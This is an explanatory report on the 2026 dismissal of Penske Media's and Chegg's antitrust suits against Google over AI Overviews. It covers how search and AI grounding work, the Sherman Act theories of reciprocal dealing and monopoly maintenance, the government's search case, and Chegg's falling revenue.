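# The 2026 dismissal of Penske Media's and Chegg's antitrust suits against Google over AI Overviews

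## The ruling, AI Overviews and the antitrust law involved

On 30 September 2026 Amit Mehta, a federal district judge in Washington, D.C., granted Google's motions to dismiss the amended complaints in two antitrust lawsuits over AI Overviews, the AI-written answers that Google shows above the ordinary links on its results page. Chegg, an education technology company, filed one suit, and Penske Media Corporation, which owns *Rolling Stone*, *Variety*, *Billboard* and *The Hollywood Reporter*, filed the other. Both companies argued that Google used its dominance in search to take their online content for AI Overviews without paying for it. Mehta wrote that the claims "fail to get out of the starting gate", according to Abu-Fadel (2026), *Judge dismisses Chegg, Penske antitrust suits over Google AI Overviews*, which cites Reuters' report of the ruling.

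The two companies said publishers had to let Google use their material in AI features for free or risk losing visibility in search results, according to PYMNTS's *US Judge Dismisses Publisher Antitrust Cases Against Google Over AI Search* (2026). Mehta wrote that he was not "unsympathetic" to publishers. But in a 41-page memorandum he held that the two companies did not "plead facts sufficient to establish the particular antitrust violations they alleged", as Jarrod Jones reported in The A.V. Club's *Judge tosses out antitrust lawsuits against Google*. The largest gap in their case was the lack of an agreement. The publishers had described an expectation that Google would send them visitors, and Mehta held that this was not enough. He did not decide whether Google's use of the content infringes copyright, and the publishers can appeal.

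### How a web page reaches an AI Overview

Google began showing AI Overviews to users in the United States in May 2024. An ordinary results page is mainly a list of links with a line or two of preview text under each. An AI Overview is a few sentences or paragraphs of new text that a language model writes in response to the query, though most of the technology behind it is as old as web search.

Suppose *Variety* publishes an article on why a film studio cancelled a sequel. The article passes through these steps:

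1. Crawling. Googlebot, the program that Google uses to collect web pages, requests the article from *Variety*'s server and copies it. It finds new pages largely by following links from pages it already has.
2. Indexing. Google stores the copy in its index, an enormous database of web pages, together with information about the page's words, subject, date and links.
3. Retrieval. A user asks why the studio cancelled the sequel. Google searches its index, not the live web, and ranks the pages that seem most relevant. For an AI Overview it may also run several related searches, for instance on the studio's finances or the film's director.
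4. Grounding. Google feeds material from the retrieved pages to a version of its Gemini model along with the user's question, and the model bases its answer on them. Engineers also call this retrieval-augmented generation. Without it, the model would have only what it absorbed in training, which may be out of date, and it would make more mistakes.
5. Display. Google puts the finished answer at the top of the results page, with links to some of the pages behind it, and the ordinary results further down.

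A user who learns enough from the answer may leave without opening any website, which people in the industry call a zero-click search. *Variety* then gets no visit, and so no chance to show an advertisement or sell a subscription.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026), filed in a separate case against Google, describes how search engines crawl, index and rank pages. It stresses that they also use records of what users type and which results they click. More of this data helps a search engine crawl the sites people want, cover common queries in its index, and rank results better.

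Training is a different use of the same article. Before any user asks a question, engineers run huge quantities of text through the model and adjust its internal numbers, or parameters, so that it gets better at predicting text. The model does not look the article up afterwards. Grounding happens when a user asks a question, and it depends on the article itself. The difference matters for publishers' options because a control that stopped one use did not necessarily stop the other.

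The publishers objected to Google using a single copy of a page for both ordinary search and AI answers. Insurance Journal's *Google’s AI Previews Erode the Internet, Educational Tech Company Says in Lawsuit* (2025) reports that Chegg described the older arrangement as a trade. Publishers let Google crawl their sites and received search referral traffic, the visits that come when people click a link in search results, while Google earned advertising money from the results. Penske similarly complained that Google unfairly harvested pages indexed for ordinary search to use in its AI answers, with no way to opt out, according to the Ars Technica report reproduced in Slashdot's *Judge Dismisses Chegg and Penske Antitrust Lawsuits Targeting Google AI Search* (2026).

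### What publishers could block in 2025

Publishers did have some controls when they filed the suits, before the newer opt-outs arrived. They were blunt ones.

The oldest control is robots.txt, a plain text file that tells crawlers which of a website's pages they may fetch. Compliance is voluntary, but Google follows the file's instructions. A publisher that used it to block Googlebot stopped Google from copying its pages, which kept their text out of AI Overviews but also lost the publisher its normal place in search results. Google might still list a blocked page if other sites linked to it, but would show only the address. Blocking most other AI companies' crawlers carried no such risk. A publisher could block OpenAI's training crawler, for example, and keep all its visitors from Google.

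Google introduced Google-Extended in September 2023, in response to publishers who wanted to stay in search but out of AI training. It is a label that site owners can add to robots.txt, not a separate crawler, and it controls how Google uses pages that Googlebot has already collected. Blocking Google-Extended kept a site's content out of the training of future Gemini models, and out of grounding in the Gemini chatbot and in Vertex AI, Google's service for business customers. It did not hurt the site's search ranking. It also did not keep the content out of AI Overviews, because Google treated those as a feature of Search, subject to the rules for Googlebot.

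The remaining option was nosnippet, an instruction that a publisher places in a page's code. It originally removed the preview text beneath a search result. Google extended it to AI Overviews, so that a page with the instruction could not be used as direct input to an answer. The page stayed in the index and could still rank, but it appeared in the ordinary results as a headline and a link with no description, which gives a reader less reason to click. A publisher could reduce this effect by hiding only certain passages or limiting the preview's length, though the same limits then applied to ordinary snippets. Nosnippet did not control whether a page was used for training.

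In 2025, a publisher had no way to opt out of AI Overviews alone. It could keep its text out of them, but every method also reduced its presence in ordinary search.

### What the Sherman Act forbids

The publishers brought their main claims under the Sherman Act, the basic American antitrust statute, which Congress passed in 1890. Its first two sections cover different kinds of conduct.

Section 1 bans contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Since almost any contract restrains somebody's trade a little, courts read the ban as applying only to unreasonable restraints. They treat a few kinds of agreement, such as price-fixing between competitors, as illegal without further inquiry. For most others, they weigh the harm to competition against the benefits. In every case, the plaintiff must show that at least two separate parties made an agreement, because a company acting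 alone does not violate Section 1.

An agreement can count under antitrust law even if one party entered it unwillingly. Two kinds of pressured agreement, tying and reciprocal dealing, are relevant to the publishers' suits. In tying, a seller supplies one product only to customers who also take a second, separate product. The International Salt Company leased its patented salt-processing machines to canneries on condition that they also bought its salt, and the Supreme Court ruled against it in 1947. In reciprocal dealing, a firm trades with another only if the other supplies it with something in return, as when a large manufacturer buys parts only from suppliers who ship their goods on its railway. Lawyers call the arrangement coercive when market power forces the other side to accept it. Chegg's suit alleged coercive reciprocal dealing, in which Google supplied search traffic and demanded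 content for AI in return.

Section 2 forbids monopolising a market or attempting to, even by a firm acting alone. Being a monopolist is legal, and so is charging a monopolist's prices. A plaintiff has to prove that the firm holds monopoly power in a properly defined market, and that it gained or kept that power by something other than a superior product, business acumen or historical accident. Keeping a monopoly by such other means is called monopoly maintenance. In the best-known modern example, the federal appeals court in Washington held in 2001 that Microsoft had illegally protected its Windows monopoly, in part through contracts that kept rival web browsers out of the most efficient channels for reaching users.

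This line is hard to draw for product improvements. A better search page can take business from other companies and still be the kind of competition that antitrust law is meant to encourage. Google said AI Overviews were such an improvement, and the publishers disagreed.

Private companies can enforce both sections, and if they win they collect three times their losses. But a private plaintiff must prove more than lost money. It also needs antitrust standing, meaning that its injury must be of the kind antitrust law is meant to prevent, and in the market where competition was harmed. If a monopolist shuts out a rival and prices rise, the rival and the customers are the natural plaintiffs. A business harmed by a side effect in another market may have no claim, even if the monopolist broke the law.

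### How a judge decides a motion to dismiss

Both suits ended on motions to dismiss, before anyone had to prove anything. In a motion to dismiss, the defendant asks the judge to end the case because the facts alleged in the complaint, even if true, do not show a violation of the law.

The judge works almost entirely from the complaint. The judge disregards statements that merely assert a legal conclusion, such as that the defendant made an unlawful agreement. The judge then takes the factual allegations (who did what, when and on what terms) as true, draws reasonable inferences in the plaintiff's favour, and decides whether they plausibly support every element of the violation. A Section 1 claim fails if the complaint contains no facts from which one could infer an agreement, even if it is rich in detail about market power and lost revenue.

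The Supreme Court set this standard in a 2007 antitrust case, *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly*. Customers had accused the regional telephone companies of conspiring to stay out of one another's territories. The companies had stayed out, but the Court held that this did not make a conspiracy plausible, because it was equally consistent with each company acting for its own reasons. Since then, a Section 1 plaintiff has had to allege facts that point towards an agreement, not just conduct that one would expect anyway.

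For the purposes of the motion, Mehta had to assume that the publishers' account of their losses was true. He made no finding that Google had treated them fairly or that AI Overviews had caused them no losses. In practice, the dismissal denied the publishers access to evidence. A plaintiff that survives a motion to dismiss can normally demand the defendant's internal documents and question its employees under oath, and such evidence could have mattered a good deal in a case about why Google built a product in a certain way.

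### The government's case before the same judge

The publishers had some reason to hope for a better result, because Mehta had already ruled that Google was an illegal monopolist. The Justice Department and a group of states sued the company in October 2020 over the deals that put its search engine on phones and browsers. After a nine-week trial without a jury, Mehta found in August 2024 that Google had violated Section 2 by maintaining monopolies in the markets for general search services and for the text advertisements that appear beside search results.

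He found that Google handled 89.2% of American search queries in 2020, up from 80% in 2009, and close to 95% of those on mobile devices. Microsoft's Bing had about 6% of all queries. Google broke the law through agreements, worth more than $26 billion a year to Apple and other distributors, that made it the exclusive default search engine on their products. Its size alone would not have been illegal. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, those deals closed off roughly half the search market to rivals and deprived them of user data. With less data, a rival's results stayed worse, so it attracted fewer users and less advertising money and could not afford to bid for the defaults that would have brought it more data.

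Mehta's earlier ruling against Google gave publishers a strong basis for alleging monopoly power, which is usually one of the most expensive things to prove. It did not give them the rest of a Section 2 claim, because the violation he found was paying distributors for default placement and did not include AI Overviews or the treatment of websites.

Mehta came closer to their grievance in his September 2025 opinion on remedies, quoted in *Forget it. Publishers can’t leave Google. That’s a problem* (Kint, 2026), an article by the head of Digital Content Next, a publishers' trade association. He wrote that publishers were "between a rock and a hard place". They could not opt out of having their content displayed in AI Overviews or used to fine-tune Google's search models, and blocking Google's crawling altogether was "not a tenable choice". The remark about display is a little too strong, because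 nosnippet did keep a page's text out of AI Overviews, but he was right that publishers could not in practice get out without damaging their ordinary listings. Kint reports that organic search still brings a representative set of the association's members about 23% of their traffic. The association has an interest in the dispute, but a figure anywhere near that size explains why so few publishers would consider leaving Google.

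Mehta's remedies, which run for six years, address competition between search engines and do not require Google to offer publishers an opt-out. He barred exclusive distribution contracts and required Google to share some search data with qualified competitors and syndicate results to them, including certain generative AI companies that plan to compete in search. Google kept the Chrome browser and Android operating system, and it may still pay Apple to be a search option on the iPhone. The remedies took effect on 3 February 2026. More than three months later, Google had not shared any data, according to MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Says Apple Chose Its Search Engine* (2026), because a technical committee had not settled the licence terms, the privacy safeguards or how to decide which competitors qualify.

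Both sides have appealed to the Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit. Bloomberg Law's *Google to Appeal US Court Ruling of Illegal Monopoly in Search* (2026) reported that Google filed its notice on 16 January 2026 and asked for the ruling to be put on hold during the appeal. Google wants the whole judgment overturned. "Competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws", it argues, as quoted in MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026), and it says it won the defaults with the best product at the best price. The government answers that even the best product would not entitle Google to hobble its rivals through exclusionary contracts.

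The Justice Department and the states filed their own notices on 3 February. They say Mehta should have considered whether a ban on Google's payments to distributors was necessary to restore competition before rejecting it out of concern for the distributors. The American Antitrust Institute (2026), a competition advocacy group, has asked the appeals court to order such a ban.

The appeal was still pending in early December 2026. The court had not scheduled oral argument when the government filed its final brief on 21 October, though the two sides have jointly asked for a date as early as 9 December, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. If the appeals court agrees with Google that general search services are not a proper market, the next publisher to sue will have to prove Google's monopoly power from scratch.

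### Timeline of the two suits

- 24 February 2025: Chegg sues Google. Insurance Journal described the case as probably the first in which a single company accused Google of breaking antitrust law through AI Overviews. An Arkansas newspaper had made similar claims in a 2023 class action on behalf of the news industry.
- 12 September 2025: Penske files its complaint, ten days after Mehta's remedies opinion.
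- 6 November 2025: Google moves to dismiss Penske's complaint, according to the case record in The Fashion Law's *Penske Media Corporation v. Google LLC*.
- January 2026: Google moves to dismiss the amended complaints.
- 12 February 2026: Penske files its opposition.
- March 2026: Mehta rejects similar claims by another publisher.
- Early May 2026: Mehta turns down the plaintiffs' request for oral argument as "unnecessary" and says he will schedule it later if he needs it, as reported in MLex's *Chegg, Penske Media denied US motion for oral argument* (2026).
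- 25 August 2026: Mehta hears oral argument after all. Kint, who was in the courtroom, heard him say that the situation "all seems really unfair".
- 30 September 2026: Mehta dismisses both suits.

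## Penske Media's case against Google

Penske Media Corporation is a Los Angeles company that owns more than 25 print and online titles, including *Billboard* (founded in 1894), *Variety* (1905), *The Hollywood Reporter* (1930) and *Rolling Stone* (1967). About 120 million people in the United States visit its sites each month, and nearly twice as many worldwide, according to its *Complaint* (2025). Nearly 800 of its employees work on publishing.

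Much of what Penske's publications produce is free to read, so the company depends on visits. In July 2025, the day after Ozzy Osbourne died, *Rolling Stone* ran a piece by a journalist who had interviewed him more than 20 times. It was free to anyone who found it through Google, and *Rolling Stone* earned money from the advertisements beside it. The magazine also reviews products such as wireless earbuds, and Penske often gets a commission when readers buy them through its affiliate links. Subscriptions depend on visits too, because people usually want to sample a publication before paying for it. In recent years Google had supplied almost all of Penske's visits from search engines and roughly half of its visits overall.

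### Why Penske chose antitrust law

Outside lawyers thought a copyright suit would have been hard to win. Mailyn Fidler, a law professor at the University of New Hampshire, pointed out in CJR's *The Creative Approach Behind Penske’s AI Lawsuit* (2025) that Google does not directly take the publishers' wording for AI Overviews. Copyright protects wording much better than it protects facts. The timing was also poor, because in June 2025 one federal judge had ruled that the AI company Anthropic broke no law by training its chatbot on copyrighted books, and another had thrown out a suit by authors against Meta.

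The complaint supports Fidler's reading in one passage, where Penske wrote that AI Overviews are often not "substantially similar" to the articles behind them. Courts use substantial similarity as a test for copyright infringement, so Penske was more or less accepting that many of the answers it objected to did not infringe copyright.

Suing under antitrust law also let Penske rely on Mehta's 2024 finding that Google was an illegal monopolist. John Mark Newman, an antitrust scholar at the University of Memphis, told CJR that this finding improved the suit's chances. He described Penske's main theory, reciprocal dealing, as an old one that federal enforcers had used against conglomerates in the 1960s. In the best-known case of that period, a large food company bought a maker of dried onion and garlic and pressed its suppliers to buy their seasonings from that maker. Penske alleged that Google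 put the same kind of pressure on websites.

Publishers that relied on Google for visitors had long been reluctant to sue it. Axios' *Publishers shift AI ire to Google* attributed their change in attitude to falling traffic, which left them with less to lose.

### The "fundamental fair exchange"

Penske's case centred on a phrase from a 2020 Google blog post, which described a "fundamental fair exchange between Google and the web", in which Google crawls and links to websites and the websites gain free visitors. Penske treated this as an ordinary trade in which Google sells visits to publishers in return for content. The two sides later disputed whether it was an agreement in the legal sense.

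According to Penske, the exchange began to go wrong before generative AI. From 2012, Google's results page included panels that answered some questions directly. Google then added featured snippets, which are longer excerpts from web pages, and in 2015 a list of related questions with an excerpt under each. Readers who got their answer from an excerpt had less need to click. The French news agency Agence France-Presse had already sued over similar excerpts in Google News. The case settled, and Google paid to license the agency's content for a time, starting in 2007. Most publishers got no such deal, and until 2019 they could not refuse the excerpts without leaving Google's search results.

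Penske argued that generative AI made the problem much worse because an AI model can rewrite a whole article instead of quoting a few lines. Google began testing AI answers in search in May 2023 and launched them as AI Overviews a year later. In May 2025 it gave all American users access to AI Mode, which shows an AI answer without the usual results page. *Variety* expected visitors in return for letting Googlebot copy its articles. Google now also used those copies to train its models and ground their answers, and those answers reduced the number of visitors.

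Entertainment Law Review describes the original exchange as unproblematic in itself, but Penske argued that a price of zero had always been a sign of Google's power, given how much advertising money Google made from search. Penske wrote in its complaint that AI Overviews took the deal from "barely tolerable to intolerably exploitative".

Penske's best evidence came from Google documents that the Justice Department's case had made public. Google staff had written that publishers faced a "forced choice". In April 2024 they considered how much control publishers should have over the use of their content in AI search, and drew a "hard red line" at letting them opt out of grounding. The documents described grounding as "evolving into a space for monetization" and recommended making changes with "no public announcement". Nine months earlier, Google had publicly said that publishers should have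 choice and control over their content.

These documents are quite damaging to Google on the question of pressure. They show that Google considered giving publishers more control, knew why publishers might want it, and decided against it at least partly for commercial reasons, though they don't show that publishers had agreed to anything.

### What Google withholds and what it takes

Penske argued that no other source could replace visits from search, because people who use a search engine are looking for something in particular, whereas people scrolling through social media come across articles by chance. It also argued that Google, which handles about nine in ten American searches, was in effect the only large supplier of these visits.

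Google used this position, in Penske's account, to demand three kinds of content beyond what it needed for ordinary search. SiliconANGLE (2025) summarised the complaint in similar terms, with search referral traffic as the thing for sale and the three kinds of content as the condition. They were:

- content for republishing, meaning text that Google shows to users on its own page, as in a featured snippet
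- content for training Google's AI models
- content for grounding the models' answers.

Publishers got no payment for any of the three, and they could refuse them all only by blocking Googlebot and losing their visits from Google search.

In its *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss Plaintiffs’ Amended Complaint* (2026), Penske Media Corporation then described what would happen if several strong search engines competed. *Billboard* could turn away an engine that wanted to use its content for AI without paying, and still get visitors from the others. That engine would have to offer money or do without *Billboard*. Penske argued that *Billboard* had no other engine to turn to because Google had shut out its rivals.

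Some real-world evidence supported this. Neil Vogel, head of the magazine publisher People Inc., said that blocking AI companies' crawlers had brought his company more calls from those companies, but not from Google, Axios reported. Google uses one crawler for both search and AI, so he could not block it in the same way. An OpenAI executive had also testified in the government's case that OpenAI lacked Google's leverage over publishers because it sent them less traffic.

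Penske did not think a separate opt-out from AI Overviews would solve the problem. Links in an AI Overview get the most prominent position on the page. If *Variety* opted out while other entertainment sites stayed in, those sites would appear above it. Each publisher would therefore have a reason to stay in, even though publishers as a group would do better if they all left. Penske called this a race to the bottom. The argument meant that Google could not necessarily end the dispute by adding an opt-out.

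### What other companies pay

Penske pointed to licences that publishers had sold to AI companies as evidence that Google, which paid nothing, was paying too little. It gave a payment figure for only one deal, between OpenAI and the German publisher Axel Springer, which a press report put in the "tens of millions" of dollars. It also listed OpenAI's agreements with the Associated Press, Condé Nast, News Corp and *The Atlantic*, and a deal that let Amazon train its models on material from *The New York Times*. The Association of American Publishers had counted more than 50 AI licences for written works. Penske cited an estimate that the market for AI content could approach $30 billion a year by 2034.

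Some of the deals covered only certain uses. *The Washington Post* agreed in April 2025 to let ChatGPT display summaries and quotations from its reporting, and the newspaper's announcement did not mention training. The AI search company Perplexity offered publishers a share of revenue when its answers cited them, while other companies paid flat fees for training. Penske argued that companies would not price these uses differently if they were all one product.

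Google also pays for some content. According to Axios, it bought a news feed from the Associated Press for its Gemini app, and its 2024 deal with the discussion site Reddit, which covers training, is reportedly worth about $60 million a year. These deals help Penske show that the content has a price. But Google pays Reddit even though it also sends Reddit many visitors, which somewhat weakens the claim that Google can use its search monopoly to get everything free.

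The licences prove that a market exists, but they are weaker evidence of what Google would have paid Penske, because most of the terms are secret and AI companies may be paying partly to avoid copyright suits. Roger Lynch, Condé Nast's chief executive, said at the same conference as Vogel that he would not expect AI companies to renew their deals if publishers lost those suits. If he is right, the price of some of this content could fall close to zero even without a search monopoly. At this stage, though, Penske only had to allege plausibly that Google would have paid it something.

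### The claims in the amended complaint

The first complaint had six counts, two of them for reciprocal dealing. In an amended version, reported in MLex's *Publishers add tying claim in amended US antitrust complaint against Google* (2025) on 4 December, Penske added a claim about how Google presents AI Overviews to its users. The amended complaint made these claims:

- Reciprocal dealing, under Sections 1 and 2 of the Sherman Act: Google gives publishers search visits only if they also supply content for other uses, including AI.
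- Monopoly maintenance, under Section 2: free content helps Google protect its search monopoly, because competitors have to pay for theirs.
- Tying, under Section 2: people who want to use Google's search engine have to take AI Overviews with it.
- Monopoly leveraging, under Section 2: Google uses its power in search to gain an advantage in online publishing.
- Attempted monopolisation, under Section 2: Google is trying to take over online publishing and has a dangerous chance of succeeding.
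- Unjust enrichment, under state law: Google has unfairly kept a benefit that it gained at Penske's expense.

The suit centered on a claim of reciprocal dealing, and most of the other claims relied on the same facts. Penske Media Corporation asked Mehta to treat reciprocal dealing as courts have often treated tying, as illegal without weighing harms and benefits. Penske argued that if he did weigh them, the harms were still greater. Even if users liked AI Overviews, Penske did not count that as a benefit, because in its view Google was only sharing with them some of the value it had taken from publishers.

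In its monopoly maintenance claim, Penske argued that Google put companies trying to build competing AI search engines at a disadvantage. These companies need up-to-date articles to ground their answers. If they have to buy the articles and Google does not, they start with higher costs, and Google's monopoly becomes harder to challenge. Penske presented its own lost income as the means by which Google gained this advantage.

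The tying claim is different because it concerns pressure on Google's users, who cannot turn AI Overviews off. The claim would be much the same even if Google had paid for every article. This fits a little awkwardly with the rest of the brief, where Penske insisted that it objected only to the use of content Google had obtained by coercion, not to AI Overviews as such.

The leveraging and attempted monopolisation claims both concerned online publishing and look like the weakest of the Sherman Act claims. Penske acknowledged that some courts doubt whether leveraging is still a separate offence. For attempted monopolisation, it needed to show that Google was close to dominating online publishing. It argued that Google's share was "significant" because more than 80% of searches with an AI Overview end without a click, but that figure doesn't measure how much of the country's online reading happens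 on Google.

Penske brought the unjust enrichment claim partly as a fallback. It wanted payment for the use of its articles in training and grounding, even when the model did not reproduce them closely enough to raise a copyright question.

### The markets Penske alleged

An antitrust plaintiff must define a market so that the court can judge whether the defendant has power in it or has harmed competition there. Penske alleged seven markets, all limited to the United States.

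| Market | What changes hands | Google's alleged role |
|---|---|---|
| General search services | Search results for users | Monopolist |
| Search referral traffic | Visits to publishers' websites | Dominant seller |
| Input market for search | Publishers' content for the search index | Dominant buyer |
| Republishing content | The right to show publishers' text | Buyer that pays nothing |
| Training content | The right to train AI models on the text | Buyer that pays nothing |
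| Grounding content | The right to base AI answers on the text | Buyer that pays nothing |
| Online publishing | Articles and other written information online | Competitor of the publishers |

Mehta had already found a monopoly in general search services. Penske derived the next two markets from that one, arguing that a company with so much control over search must also control the visits that come from search, and must be the only buyer that really matters for content to put in a search index. Economists call this kind of buying power monopsony, and a company that has it can pay suppliers too little.

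Penske alleged three markets for AI content, covering republishing, training and grounding, to identify what Google was extracting. Because the same article can serve all three uses, a judge might treat them as a single market. Penske argued that even then, Google would still be using its power in search to get the content free.

Online publishing was the broadest of the seven markets. It covered news, magazines, reports and "other types of information" on websites and apps, but excluded print. Penske needed this market to be broad enough to include AI Overviews because it claimed Google had become a publisher itself.

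### Two injuries

Penske Media Corporation (PMC) wrote that Google's conduct "injures PMC twice over". It said that Google took its content for republishing, training and grounding without paying for it, and that PMC lost visits and the advertising, commissions and subscriptions they would have brought.

Penske claimed underpayment even though Google had never paid it for search access. Penske argued that the price had effectively fallen because Google now received more content rights and sent fewer visitors in return.

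Penske cited outside studies of how AI Overviews affect clicks, along with some figures of its own, as evidence that it had lost visits. It said that AI Overviews appeared on about 20% of the searches that returned links to its sites by early 2025, and that its affiliate revenue from search had fallen by more than a third from its peak by the end of 2024. Search Engine Land reported that Penske blamed AI Overviews for this drop. The complaint did not give the date of the peak, and AI Overviews launched only in May 2024, so part of the fall may have come earlier or had other causes. Penske gave no total for the visits it had lost.

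Penske had good reason to count the injuries separately, because either can happen without the other. If Google trains a model on a *Billboard* article that no user asks about, Penske loses a possible licence fee but no reader. If an AI Overview about the music charts draws only on other companies' articles, Penske may lose a reader even though Google used none of its work. A court would also measure the losses differently, using licence fees for the first and advertising and sales records for the second.

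Alleging separate injuries also gave Penske two ways to show harm in the right market, as antitrust standing requires. Penske said it was underpaid as a seller in the markets for content, and that it lost visits as a buyer in the market for search referral traffic and as a competitor in online publishing. It argued that either injury was enough to let it sue for reciprocal dealing, so the claim could survive if Mehta rejected one of them.

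The two amounts might still overlap. If Google had bought a licence to ground its answers in *Variety*'s articles, *Variety* would have had a fee, but Google would still have shown the answers and some readers would have stayed on Google's page. If *Variety* had refused to sell, it might have kept more of those readers but would have had no fee. Penske seems to recognise this in its first complaint, which says publishers would have earned money by "either" licensing their content or selling advertising. A jury would have had to avoid paying Penske for both outcomes, at least for grounding and republishing.

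Penske also argued that AI Overviews would eventually harm Google's users, even if they found the feature convenient now. Publishers with less income would hire fewer reporters and publish less, which would leave Google with poorer material for answering questions. Penske needed such an argument because its own lost business would not have been enough for an antitrust claim.

### What Penske asked the court to order

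In its first complaint, Penske Media Corporation asked for a jury trial and triple damages on its antitrust claims. It alleged "millions of dollars of harm" but did not name a sum. It also sought restitution, either a fair price for the content Google had used in training and grounding or the profits Google had made from it, and asked that Google pay its legal costs.

Penske also asked for a permanent injunction to stop the conduct, but did not say what Google would have to change. It had already argued that the obvious remedy, letting publishers stay in search while refusing AI uses, would not be enough while AI Overviews appeared above the ordinary links. An order that fully addressed its complaint might therefore have had to cover the layout of Google's results page as well as payment for content.

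## Chegg's case against Google

Chegg sued Google in February 2025, more than six months before Penske did, and on much the same theory. But chatbots had been drawing students away from Chegg's homework help since before AI Overviews existed, which made it harder to tell how much of Chegg's decline Google had caused.

### What Chegg sells

Chegg's main product is Chegg Study Pack, a subscription that offers students step-by-step help with coursework, a maths problem solver, and writing tools such as grammar checks and plagiarism scans. AI models, calculation software and human experts contribute to the answers. The company also sells advertising, language lessons and job training, but academic services brought in 88% of its revenue in 2024, according to Chegg's *Form 10-K* (2026), its annual report to the US securities regulator.

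Many students find Chegg through a search engine. Chegg's database holds 135 million questions, according to EMARKETER's *Chegg vs. Google*, so a student who pastes a thermodynamics problem into Google has a fair chance of finding the same problem on Chegg. The student can then subscribe to read the worked solution. Chegg continually needs new subscribers to replace those who graduate.

An AI Overview can replace this service more completely than it can replace a magazine article. A homework problem usually has one correct answer, and a student who finds that answer and the steps leading to it on Google has little reason to open Chegg's page. A summary of *Rolling Stone*'s piece on Ozzy Osbourne leaves out most of what makes the piece worth reading. A missed visit may also cost Chegg more, because Penske usually loses the chance to show an advertisement, while Chegg loses someone who might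 have paid for several months.

Google can also do without Chegg's content more easily than Penske's. A capable language model can solve many standard physics or accounting problems by itself, but it needs a source to report what Osbourne told an interviewer. Even if Chegg had kept its pages out of AI Overviews, Google might well have answered the same students' questions. This weakens Chegg's claim that Google would have paid for its content in a competitive market.

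### The complaint of February 2025

According to eWeek's *Chegg Files Seminal Antitrust Lawsuit About Google’s AI Overviews Feature*, Nathan Schultz, then Chegg's chief executive, told investors that the company's three main arguments were reciprocal dealing, monopoly maintenance and unjust enrichment.

*Chegg v. Google complaint* (2025), a post on the AI-lawsuit blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, reproduces the complaint's central passage on reciprocal dealing. Chegg argued that Google had added a condition to the old exchange of content for visits, requiring publishers who wanted to stay in the search index to also supply content for AI Overviews, for training the models behind them, and for featured snippets, including a "Questions and Answers" format that looks much like Chegg's own product.

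Chegg argued that without its monopoly, Google would have to pay separately for the right to republish content and train models on it, or publishers would limit or block its crawler. Under the monopoly, Chegg wrote, publishers "are forced to acquiesce".

Engadget's *Educational tech company Chegg sues Google over AI Overviews* reports that Chegg included, as an example, a screenshot of an AI Overview that took details from a Chegg page without crediting it. The page appeared further down in the search results. A screenshot can show that this happened, but not how often. Correct solutions to the same problem also tend to look alike, so Chegg would probably have needed Google's records to prove which pages the model had used.

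Chegg wrote that it depended on Google referrals for "a large portion of the revenue" it spent on producing content, NBC Connecticut reported. Schultz said traffic from non-subscribers, the people Chegg hopes to sign up, was down 49% in January 2025, compared with a decline of 8% in the second quarter of 2024, according to Silicon Republic's *Edtech Chegg sues Google over alleged loss caused by AI*.

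Chegg asked for damages, restitution, Google's profits from the conduct, and an order to stop it. Chegg also warned that AI search could leave the internet "hollowed out" by reducing demand for original content, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Chegg sues Google, claims AI search is harming digital publishers*.

On 25 July 2025, Google moved to dismiss Chegg's amended complaint. In its reply a month later, Chegg called itself "a direct victim" of Google's conduct, according to MLex's *Chegg urges US judge to reject Google's move to dismiss antitrust case* (2025). It also argued, as Penske later did, that Google had shut out the other search engines Chegg could have turned to for traffic.

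### How Chegg's claims compared with Penske's

Penske's suit contained all three of Chegg's main arguments. Both companies also said Google had become a publisher competing with them, and neither thought an opt-out from AI Overviews would be enough. Chegg argued that the links of publishers who opted out would still appear below the AI answers, where fewer people would see them.

Penske also alleged tying, monopoly leveraging and attempted monopolisation, which Schultz did not list among Chegg's arguments. Penske treated grounding as a separate use of its content with its own market. Chegg described the same process but mentioned only republishing and training as uses Google should pay for.

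The two companies also explained monopoly maintenance differently, at least in public. Penske argued that Google harmed competing AI search engines, while Schultz told investors that Google was using its power to "muscle out" companies like Chegg. Penske's version fits the law better, because monopoly maintenance concerns the market where the defendant has its monopoly, and Chegg does not run a search engine.

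Chegg could trace its losses more easily than Penske, which had to follow them through several kinds of income and many titles. Chegg had a single main product, and fewer visitors meant fewer new subscribers. Its difficulty was proving why it had fewer visitors.

### Chegg's finances before and after the suit

Chegg's revenue was falling before it sued and fell much faster afterwards. The annual figures below come from its filings, and the quarterly ones come from StockStory's *Chegg (NYSE:CHGG) Surprises With Q2 CY2026 Sales But Stock Drops* (2026) and EconoTimes' *Chegg Projects Fourth-Quarter Revenue of $38 Million to $40 Million* (2026).

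| Period | Revenue | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $617.6 million | −14% |
| 2025 | $376.9 million | −39% |
| April to June 2026 | $51.9 million | −51% |
| July to September 2026 | $46.5 million | −40% |

Subscriptions account for most of the loss. In August 2025 Chegg reported 2.6 million subscribers, 40% fewer than a year earlier, which implies a loss of about 1.7 million. Revenue from academic services fell by $235 million in 2025, and Chegg attributed $224 million of that to subscriptions, "primarily related to reduced traffic". Revenue from job training and language lessons, which depend less on students looking up answers, fell by only 7%.

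Chegg's net loss shrank from $837 million in 2024 to $103 million in 2025, but the 2024 loss included a $677 million write-down, mostly of businesses and other assets Chegg had bought.

On the day it sued, Chegg also began a strategic review of options such as a sale and hired Goldman Sachs to advise on them. Morris (2025) reported in *Online education company Chegg sues Google* that Chegg's shares lost a third of their value, though investors were reacting to the review and poor results as well as to the lawsuit. The review ended in October 2025, when Chegg decided to stay independent. Chegg said its board had considered several proposals and thought the company could do better for shareholders on its own.

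At the same time, Chegg announced that it was cutting 388 jobs, about 45% of its staff, and that Schultz's predecessor, Dan Rosensweig, would replace him, according to Reuters' *Chegg to lay off 45% of workforce as AI disruption hits business* (2025). With an earlier round in May, the cuts totaled about 640 jobs. Chegg closed its American offices and ended the year with 595 employees, most of them outside the United States. In December the New York Stock Exchange warned Chegg that its shares had averaged less than $1 over 30 trading days, which can lead to removal from the exchange.

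Chegg now describes itself mainly as a company that teaches job skills. Its academic services brought in $30 million in the third quarter of 2026, half as much as a year earlier but still nearly two-thirds of its revenue.

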